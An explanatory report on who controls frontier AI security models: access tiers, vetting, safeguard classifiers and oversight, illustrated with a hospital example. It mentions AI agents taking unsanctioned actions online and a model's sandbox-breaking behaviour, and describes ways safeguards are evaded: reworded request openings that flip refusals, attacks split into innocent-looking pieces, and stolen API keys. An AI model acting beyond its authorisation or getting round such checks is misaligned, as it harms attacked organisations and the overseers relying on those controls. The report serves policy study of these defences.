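# Who should control powerful AI security systems: access, accountability and oversight

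## What are AI security systems, and what does it mean to control one?

An AI security system uses artificial intelligence to find or fix weaknesses in software, or to detect or stop intrusions into a computer network. Defenders have used some form of AI for this work for decades. The newer systems run on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, and can read source code, use software tools and work on a problem for hours without a person operating them. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, build what are currently the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models.

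A system that can guard a network can usually help someone break into one, so it matters who controls it. But "control" can mean several things. For example, an AI company may own a model that a hospital uses, while the hospital alone decides which of its computers the model may switch off. The hospital may still be unable to inspect the model's internals.

### Four kinds of system

Some AI security systems find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its setup that let people do things they should not be able to do. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, had several models look for such flaws. One model found that an ordinary user of a shared computing system could reach other people's data by chaining five steps. The search cost UK AISI under £150. Its engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review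 was unlikely to find it.

Other systems detect intrusions. They read telemetry, the records that computers and networks produce about their own activity, such as logins, connections and running programs. If a payroll clerk's account logs in at four in the morning from another country and starts copying personnel files, a detection system should raise an alarm. If the clerk was simply working while on holiday, the alarm is a false positive, legitimate activity wrongly flagged as an attack. Security teams care a lot about precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, because staff have to investigate the false alarms too.

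A system that responds also takes containment actions, which limit a suspected attack. It might cut a laptop off from the network when the laptop starts encrypting shared files, as ransomware does. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Warns of AI-Enabled Cyberthreats* summarises the case for letting software do this unprompted. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells security services, says intruders in 2025 took under 30 minutes on average to start moving through a network, while security teams take days to clean up.

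Finally, some systems write repairs. OpenAI's Aardvark, which was in private testing in December 2025, scans code, identifies vulnerabilities and proposes patches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Because Aardvark only proposes patches, someone else decides whether to install them.

The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) lists much the same jobs, and one product or programme often does several of them. Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* describes a national "Cyber Shield" planned by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. Its "red" agents would look for weaknesses and its "blue" agents would defend in real time. The NCSC already runs a smaller project, DROMOS, which uses frontier AI to search government code. techUK's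 *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the pilot found hundreds of potential issues.

### Why the same work serves attackers

Security work of this sort is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both defence and attack, with no technical line between the two. Defenders and attackers search for flaws in the same way. They read the code, guess at an input the programmers didn't foresee, and send it to see whether it lets them in. When they find a flaw, a defender writes a patch, while an attacker develops an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. Defenders often build exploits too, to prove that a flaw is real before spending time on a fix. Even a finished patch can help attackers, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was and attack systems that haven't installed the fix.

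Detection tools can also help both attackers and defenders. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a case from June 2026 in which attackers built a laboratory of AI agents. The agents ran malicious code against different security products to learn which techniques escaped notice. A careful defender would run the same test on those products.

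Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) conclude in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that whether AI favours attack or defence depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, rather than on the technology itself. However, they say attack is often the easier application, because exploiting one existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, the National Academies' experts also expect attackers to gain first, but think defenders may come out ahead later if someone pays for the necessary work.

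It is harder to say how much AI has helped attackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) records that experts at a July 2025 roundtable broadly agreed that AI had so far brought attackers only incremental gains. That judgement became dated in May 2026, when Google reported the first case of hackers using AI to discover and exploit a zero-day, a flaw unknown to defenders and without a fix. Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a 'zero-day.' The spyware industry is watching* discusses how this could affect the market for surveillance tools. By contrast, GAO's example from February 2026 is of a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign with stolen passwords, against devices that had no second login check. AI extended the attacker's reach in that case, but the weakness was an old one.

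### What the strongest models can do

The best public measurements come from UK AISI's cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model working alone tries to carry out an attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete solution, in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model averaged 16.

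That network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

By May a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower centres on industrial equipment, and no model had solved it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sets these results beside a broader trend. The institute estimates how long a human expert takes to do each of a set of narrower security tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its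 November 2025 estimate of every 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The estimates are less reliable for the longest tasks, because only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

UK AISI needed a harder test and spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. The company has separate corporate, management and research networks, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on its machines. It has no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. The model starts on an attacker's computer with no login and has to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research network. UK AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models,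 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded on every run they completed. An older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never managed it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

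Several of the test's conditions favoured the models. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and one of the Windows features that protect stored passwords was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's set-up also let the models pass themselves off as machines already inside the network. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Still, he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided.

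Results on real software and hardware products are more mixed. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14% and 17% on the same three levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the top difficulty tier.

GAO's assessment, released on 20 November 2026, looks at such systems from the perspective of the defenders who have to rely on them. It finds that generative AI helps detect flaws in source code and sift large volumes of network data, but that no widely accepted criteria exist for judging what these models can do in attack or defence. Buyers therefore depend mostly on sellers' claims and a few public tests. Experts told GAO about poor data quality, privacy risks, a shortage of skilled staff and fragmented regulation.

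GAO's assessment ends with 16 policy options, which it does not rank. Several directly concern control. One would require a person to authorise consequential actions that an AI system initiates. Another would have organisations keep a fallback for critical functions, such as fixed rules or manual procedures, in case the AI fails. A stricter option would restrict autonomous AI with unpredictable outputs in consequential functions until someone has certified it. These measures would apply to different people. For example, a hospital can require human sign-off, but it can hardly certify a frontier model.

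### Five powers

Corsi and colleagues define "accessibility and control" as who can access, use and operate a system as it stands, and the mechanisms that restrict this. For a security system, that definition combines decisions that different parties make at different times. It helps to separate five powers: holding the model, admitting users, granting data and permissions inside a network, authorising actions, and inspecting and stopping the system.

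Holding the model means having its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and running it on computers one controls. The holder can copy the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. The holder of a frontier model is nearly always the company that built it, but anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. UK AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months. Haigh now puts the gap at 4 to 6 months, and expects open models to match Astra's abilities in this field during 2027. If he is right, anyone with enough hardware will soon be able to hold a model with abilities that only a few companies control today.

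Whoever controls a closed model can also decide who uses it. A company may sell access to anyone or offer only vetted access, which limits a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, to people and organisations it has checked. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release and shared it through its Project Glasswing. A congressman cited in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, said roughly 50 large companies had access. Government agencies had no automatic right to access. In April 2026 the National Security Agency had the model but CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect American infrastructure, did not, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

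Providers can also give the customers they admit different levels of access. A provider can run a safeguard classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous, and it can apply stricter limits to some customers than to others. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes a model that refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk.

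The organisation that runs a network decides which logs an AI security system may read there, which accounts it may use and which machines it may access. MeriTalk's *GAO Official Warns AI Expands Risk Surface, Calls for Built-In Security* reports that Jennifer Franks, a director at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), advises agencies to treat an AI agent as a separate identity, with narrow access that expires.

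Granting a permission and authorising an action are separate decisions, although the same organisation usually makes both. Permissions determine what the system is able to do, but someone must still decide whether it may do it at a given time, to a given machine. A security analyst may approve each step, or managers may approve a whole class of steps in advance. An organisation that hires an outside firm to watch its network may hand over the power to authorise actions by contract, sometimes without much thought.

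No single party holds all the power to inspect an AI security system and stop it. The AI company can see the requests that reach its model and can suspend an account. The operator can see what happens on its own network and can disconnect the system. Public bodies such as UK AISI, or CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models (CAISI until autumn 2026), examine models but do not monitor the operator's system in use. The Federation of American Scientists says a few companies have most of the expertise, while much of the responsibility lies with governments and private bodies that have far less of it. After AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the open internet in 2026, the NCSC called for real-time oversight and warned that detecting problems afterwards would not be enough.

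### A hospital as an example

Imagine a hospital that buys a monitoring service from a security firm. The service runs on a frontier model that an AI company keeps on its own servers. It reads the hospital's logs day and night, and it can disconnect any of the computers on a list. The five powers fall out like this:

| Power | Who holds it at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Holding the model | The AI company; neither the security firm nor the hospital has a copy |
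| Admitting users | The AI company admits the security firm, which in turn signs up the hospital |
| Granting data and permissions | The hospital's head of IT security, who chooses the logs and draws up the list of computers |
| Authorising actions | Hospital managers, who approve some disconnections in advance; the analyst on duty decides the rest |
| Inspecting and stopping | Split: the hospital sees the disconnections and can unplug the service, the security firm can change its settings, and the AI company sees the model's traffic and can suspend the account |

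At 3 a.m., the system detects a computer on a hospital ward sending a large amount of data to an unfamiliar address. A thief could be copying patient records, or the maker of the ward's heart monitors could be collecting maintenance data. In the second case, cutting the connection would leave nurses without readings they need. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warned, in comments on Cyber Shield, that the wrong defensive action in medical systems can be as disruptive as the attack itself.

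The analyst on duty can stop the disconnection if the managers have left that decision to a person. She cannot find out why the model flagged the traffic as suspicious beyond what its report includes, and the AI company, which could study the model, does not know what the computer on the ward is for. If the AI company suspends the security firm's account that night because of another customer's behaviour, the hospital loses its monitoring without having any say in the decision. GAO's fallback option is meant for this kind of interruption, and only the hospital can put it in place.

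## How do AI companies decide who may use their strongest security models?

The hospital's security firm can use a frontier model only because an AI company has given it access. Getting access to most models takes little more than a credit card. AI companies now check applicants before letting them use the strongest models, and during 2026 they had to work out quickly whom to admit.

### Differential access

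In 2025, policy researchers proposed differential access, a way to choose who may use these models. It aims to give defenders better AI than attackers have. An AI company that considers only how criminals might misuse a model will tend to refuse everyone. Defenders then go without, while attackers may still steal the model or use a slightly less capable open-weight one. The researchers therefore want companies to identify useful defenders and actively help them, as well as keep other people out.

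AI companies can take three approaches to access. Under "promote access", a company offers a model widely and may add incentives for defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it. Under "manage access", it checks users and places fewer restrictions on those it trusts more. Under "deny by default", it gives access to only a few defenders.

The right approach depends partly on what the model can do. The researchers borrow a scale from UK AISI that runs from 0, no skill, to 6, the skill of a well-resourced state. They advise companies to test a model on several kinds of security work and use its highest score. A model at level 2 in one kind of work and level 5 in another counts as level 5.

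Access also depends on the defender's maturity and importance. A mature organisation protects itself well and has the staff to use AI. A break-in at an important one would cause widespread harm. Makers of operating systems are both mature and important, so the researchers would admit them early. They give similar priority to organisations such as power companies, which are important but often lack skilled staff and would need support. Independent security researchers come later because, although they have the skill, fewer people depend on their systems. Everyone admitted should meet a minimum standard that includes reasonable security, no history of malicious behaviour and a way to monitor how staff use the model.

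The researchers also sketch four example schemes:

- An accelerator gives many start-ups and established suppliers early access, so that they can build security products for critical infrastructure.
- An authorisation scheme lets a large number of independent researchers write exploits to test open-source software, while the AI company monitors them.
- A "rapid response force" of major software and security firms tries out new models and fixes the flaws it finds.
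- A testing service keeps the most dangerous models in the hands of a government or AI company, which uses them to stage mock attacks on other organisations' networks. Those organisations learn where they are weak without ever using the model.

### Anthropic: from a list of partners to an application form

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, looked most like the rapid response force. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also received Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. For everyone else,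 the only criterion Anthropic gave was the importance of their software.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy research institute IAPS, classed Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as differential access limited to a few major technology companies. Willison (2026), a programmer without access, accepted the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

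On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet its security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic also explained its choices more clearly. It said a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, were among those admitted, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

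A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Glasswing members a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that they share the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. If a Fable user asks for an exploit, a safeguard classifier blocks the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. So anyone can now use the model for most purposes, but only vetted users may use it for work that resembles an attack.

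The filter also catches some ordinary security work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber security requests than its predecessor did.

In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing and an older vetting scheme with a single three-tier programme, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access is for people who protect systems, Red Team Access is for those who stage authorised mock attacks, and Specialized Access is for those who stage them against systems such as power grids. Anthropic said existing Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access. New applicants for that tier must show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access.

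Companies with a Claude Enterprise subscription can use Mythos 5.2 without applying for vetted access, through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests fixes. On 30 November, Anthropic also opened the model to verified public-sector teams on Amazon's cloud for the US government (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). The price has fallen from $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) for Mythos Preview to a starting price of $8 for Mythos 5.2.

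### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI admitted large numbers of individuals earlier than Anthropic did. In April 2026, TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI was expanding its vetted access from a small pilot to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, with a specialised model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. In August, OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks.

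The tiers differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only with Red access, completed 95.0%. Blue access removes the filters around the model, but the model has also learned to refuse such requests. The results show that a defender who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable will gain very little from Blue. They do not show how useful Blue is for reading code or analysing malware, because OpenAI designed the test around the work that Red is meant for.

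Many defenders were already complaining about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Complaints continued after the change. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers think Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can strip the safeguards from open-weight models. Their complaint has some basis in OpenAI's current rules, because Blue users get the same safeguards as the general public on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the models that solved UK AISI's hardest range. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Even Red users need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched in November.

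Google has told the public less about its choices. In July 2026 it restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners, who use it through CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing flaws. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted at the time that Google had not published its selection criteria. Google has since launched the Fairwind Program, which offers a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes members as a "trusted group" of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists healthcare providers among high-priority defenders.

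### Applying, being refused and losing access

The table gives the main terms of the Anthropic and OpenAI tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity, secure logins; Anthropic aims to decide in two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Evidence of expertise, background checks, controlled devices; the target is two weeks, but reviews currently take longer |
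| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Mock attacks on systems such as power grids or interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 people | In-depth review with the US government; no target time |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, testing patches | Organisations and individuals | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |

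The company makes the decision in nearly every case. The exception is Specialized Access, where the US government takes part in the review. (Washington also has a list of trusted partners who get models before general release, but that is a separate arrangement.)

Anthropic publishes the more detailed criteria. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* if it has a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify if its business registration is at least a year old and it has at least two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Applicants can therefore judge their chances in advance, although Anthropic warns that meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval.

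OpenAI lists the factors it considers, including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more broadly, but doesn't explain how it weighs them. Almost any security team could claim to meet the last factor, which gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI says that buying its services or signing a contract does not guarantee access.

Finding out who has been given access is harder. OpenAI names several of the public bodies it has admitted, including NATO's communications agency, ENISA and the French, German and Polish cyber agencies. Private companies often announce their access themselves. Data Ingenious, an Indian email provider, announced in November that it had access to Mythos 5.2. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the company did not say which tier it was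 on or who in the company could use the model.

Applicants refused by Anthropic can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. This helps those who left out a document, but does little for those who think Anthropic misjudged their evidence. OpenAI describes no appeal against a refusal, although its support staff handle verification problems and defensive requests that the safeguards block by mistake. Neither company describes any external review.

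Users can lose access for several reasons. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove a firm that uses the model to serve customers without permission. Other losses follow from fixed limits or deadlines. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer platform exceeds the 75-person limit for Red Team Access, all of its workspaces lose access until it complies. OpenAI required existing individual members to have a physical security key by 1 October 2026 to keep access.

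Users can lose access even when they have followed the rules. Cyber Security News reported that Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all Glasswing partners on 12 June 2026, after an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval.

### Should a private company make this choice?

The obvious objection is that a business should not decide which of its customers, competitors and neighbours get protection first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security vendor with the model might find flaws that its rivals miss, and win their customers. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners. So were Amazon, Google and Microsoft,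 which sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. These companies also run software that a great many people depend on, so there were good security reasons to include them. But Anthropic had commercial reasons too, and outsiders cannot tell how much each influenced its choice.

Geography raises a similar problem. Glasswing had no Indian members at first. The Tech Portal reported that Nasscom, India's software industry association, wrote to Anthropic to argue that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. The June expansion included India, but Anthropic didn't name the recipients.

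The companies' main reply is that they had to act quickly. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI says that defenders have a "narrowing window" before attackers use AI at scale. If the companies are right, a slow and scrupulously fair selection process could have left everyone exposed to attacks.

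This seems a good defence of what Anthropic did in April. The company had a dangerous model and little time, and fixing a browser or an operating system protects millions of people who never apply for access, including customers of the companies left out. The defence is much weaker for the December rules. Anthropic now aims to decide most basic applications within two days. It could let refused applicants appeal to someone independent, and publish the number of refusals and the reasons for them, without delaying anyone else.

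The companies can also argue that they know their own models best. Anthropic set up Glasswing because of abilities it had observed in a model it had not released. Such knowledge helps a company judge how dangerous a model is and which uses to restrict. It helps less in deciding whether a regional hospital should get access before a water company, because that depends on how many people each serves and what happens if either fails. A health ministry or water regulator will usually know more about those things.

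Anthropic seems to accept part of this, since it reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. But it has not stated a role for the governments of applicants in other countries, such as India or Brazil. In April, Anthropic also suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the ideal home for large security projects like Glasswing. Anthropic still makes most of the decisions in the programme it expanded in October.

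A better answer to the objection is that the companies have given many more people access. Glasswing had about 50 members in April and about 200 in June, and since October anyone who does security work has been able to apply. Interact Software's *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026) shows how far access has spread. Interact, which makes internal websites for companies, had Defense Access within about three weeks of the new tiers opening.

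Open-source maintainers can also apply for Defense Access as individuals, and Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Who gets access first therefore matters less once a model has been out for several months. It still matters a lot in the first weeks after a release and in the upper tiers, which include the most capable attack tools.

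### What this means for the hospital

In the researchers' terms, the hospital is important but not very mature. People could die if its systems failed, but its small security team has no time to learn to use a frontier model. The researchers would therefore probably prefer to give a model with few safeguards to the security firm, which can protect many hospitals at once, than to the hospital's staff. Alternatively, the model's owner could run mock attacks on the hospital and tell it what to fix.

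The hospital would be unlikely to have met Glasswing's June criterion, because no single hospital serves 100 million people. The company that makes its patient-record software might have qualified. Today the hospital could apply for Defense Access itself. It would have to verify its identity, describe its security work, require more than a password to log in, and every seven days replace the keys its programs use to reach the model. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will tighten these rules and stop accepting long-lived keys.

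Such conditions are sensible, since a thief who took over the hospital's account would have a powerful hacking tool. But a hospital that cannot meet them is probably also easy for attackers to break into. The researchers would help it improve its security, which Anthropic's application process does not do. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative to support the security professionals in Daybreak who protect critical infrastructure, but the examples given are the electrical grid and water systems, not hospitals.

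The security firm's approval under Anthropic's programme covers only its own systems, so it needs a separate approval for the service it sells to the hospital. If the model monitors the network and disconnects computers on its own, Anthropic would probably treat the service as a "constrained product". The hospital could then use the service but not give the model instructions or see its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide on such applications in about a week. OpenAI does not let firms use ordinary Daybreak access for customers, and directs them to a separate partner programme.

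The hospital takes no part in these applications. If Anthropic rejects the security firm, the firm can reapply, but the hospital can only look for another supplier or apply for access itself.

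## How can a provider tell a defender from an attacker?

Suppose a hospital security tester finds a flaw in the hospital's appointments website. She asks an AI model whether anyone could exploit it, and asks for a working exploit as proof. A student practising at home on a copy of the same software sends the same request, and so does a criminal who wants the hospital's patient records. The company that provides the model has to respond to all three, usually within seconds.

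The tester can add that she works for the hospital, but the criminal can make the same claim. Such remarks can change whether a model complies. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models two requests to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download the files and delete the logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, yet all three models refused one and complied with the other. A criminal can get past a check like that by leaving out the incriminating part.

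Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, would rate the technical content of a request and ignore its stated purpose. They ask how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. On their scale, scanning private code for common flaws contributes little to an attack, and writing an exploit as well contributes meaningfully. Finding vulnerable machines online and attacking them would do nearly all of the attacker's work.

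The requests from the hospital tester, the student and the criminal all belong in the middle. Rating content this way should make a provider's decisions more consistent, but the provider still needs evidence from outside the request to tell apart three people who send the same words.

### What each check observes

Safeguard classifiers check the text of requests and answers. Anthropic adds a "safety margin", so its classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless but look too close to dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. It especially affects people responding to a break-in, because they have to show the model the attacker's code and commands. Classifiers can also miss an attack if someone splits it into small, innocent-looking requests.

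Providers also set limits by type of task. Anthropic lets everyone use its general models to review code, fix known flaws, look for new ones in their own code and sort security alerts. It warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to confirm that an exploit works. An earlier version of these rules let security professionals apply for permission to exploit flaws, but not to write ransomware, which has almost no defensive use. Task limits work well for ransomware, but they are much less useful for the hospital's tester, whose job includes writing exploits, and they may shut out the student altogether.

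A provider can instead check a user's identity and employer. The tester has a passport and an employer who will vouch for her. The student may have only a university email address, which doesn't prove much. CyberScoop reports that one operation Anthropic disrupted was an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. But a provider that turns away every student will also turn away those learning to defend networks.

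An attacker may use somebody else's identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The hackers stole several victims' AI keys, the codes that let a program use a model and charge the customer's account. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on the customer would not have stopped them, because the customer was genuine. Such thefts harm the key's owner as well as the people attacked with it.

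A provider may also ask for proof that the user owns the target or has permission to test it. This checks more directly whether the user is authorized, since the hospital's tester is allowed to attack the hospital's website but not a bank's. She could supply a signed letter, or place a code from the provider on the website to show that she controls it. However, an intruder who has already taken over the website could place the code there too.

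Permission can be unclear even when everyone knows who the testers are. In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron used Claude to get into the ChatGPT accounts of people on OpenAI's community forum, including some OpenAI employees. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* says they were taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. They used a version of Claude for "qualified cybersecurity practitioners", according to TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*. But InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) reports that the forum ran on another company's software and was formally outside the bounty. OpenAI thanked the researchers and paid them $6,500, but only for the flaw in its own login system.

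If Anthropic had demanded written permission for every target, it would probably have blocked the forum attack, and OpenAI might have learned of the problem later or from someone with worse intentions. Requiring strict proof of permission therefore hurts independent researchers, and sometimes the companies they would have warned. A good record with bug bounties doesn't prove that someone is a defender. One attacker in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he or she had also broken into and extorted.

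Finally, a provider can review behaviour over time. The hospital's tester might return to the same few systems every month, while a criminal moves through dozens of unrelated organisations. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its cyber rules. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how they link AI agents and tools into a larger operation, and no longer in technical skill. But the study covers only banned accounts, so it cannot show how many honest security firms automate their work in a similar way.

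A record of behaviour takes time to build up, so this check often catches an attack only after it has begun. It also works badly for new users. If a hospital opens an account on the night of a break-in and immediately asks about advanced attack methods, the provider has no history to judge it by.

### Two ways to combine the checks

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that the proof of identity a user must provide should depend on the content of the model's answer. A provider and outside experts would first sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk, then decide what proof each category requires. When the model starts to answer, a classifier would identify the category and the system would check whether the user has the right credentials. If the user lacks them, the system could refuse and say which proof to supply. If the classifier is unsure,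 the system could let the model answer but keep fuller records and review the answer before the user sees it.

In Wybitul's biology example, anyone could ask for basic knowledge, but gene-editing instructions would require an identity check, and some questions about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. In security, a provider might similarly give everyone general advice, require an identity check for malware analysis, and require proof of employer and target for a working exploit. But many skilled security testers have no licence comparable to the certificates governments issue for handling dangerous pathogens.

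Wybitul's best argument is that verification would let honest users get help with requests that providers already refuse, and need not make anyone less safe if the checks deter most attackers. Verification is harder to justify for requests that providers currently answer, because honest users would have to do extra work to get the same help. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of conversations with Claude. The share for security would probably be higher, because so much ordinary programming involves it.

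Wybitul acknowledges other drawbacks to the proposal. Linking real names to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access, so he suggests approving them manually in the meantime. He also says that attackers would need legitimate credentials rather than clever wording. That would make attacks harder, but the ShinyHunters case shows that some attackers already have other people's credentials.

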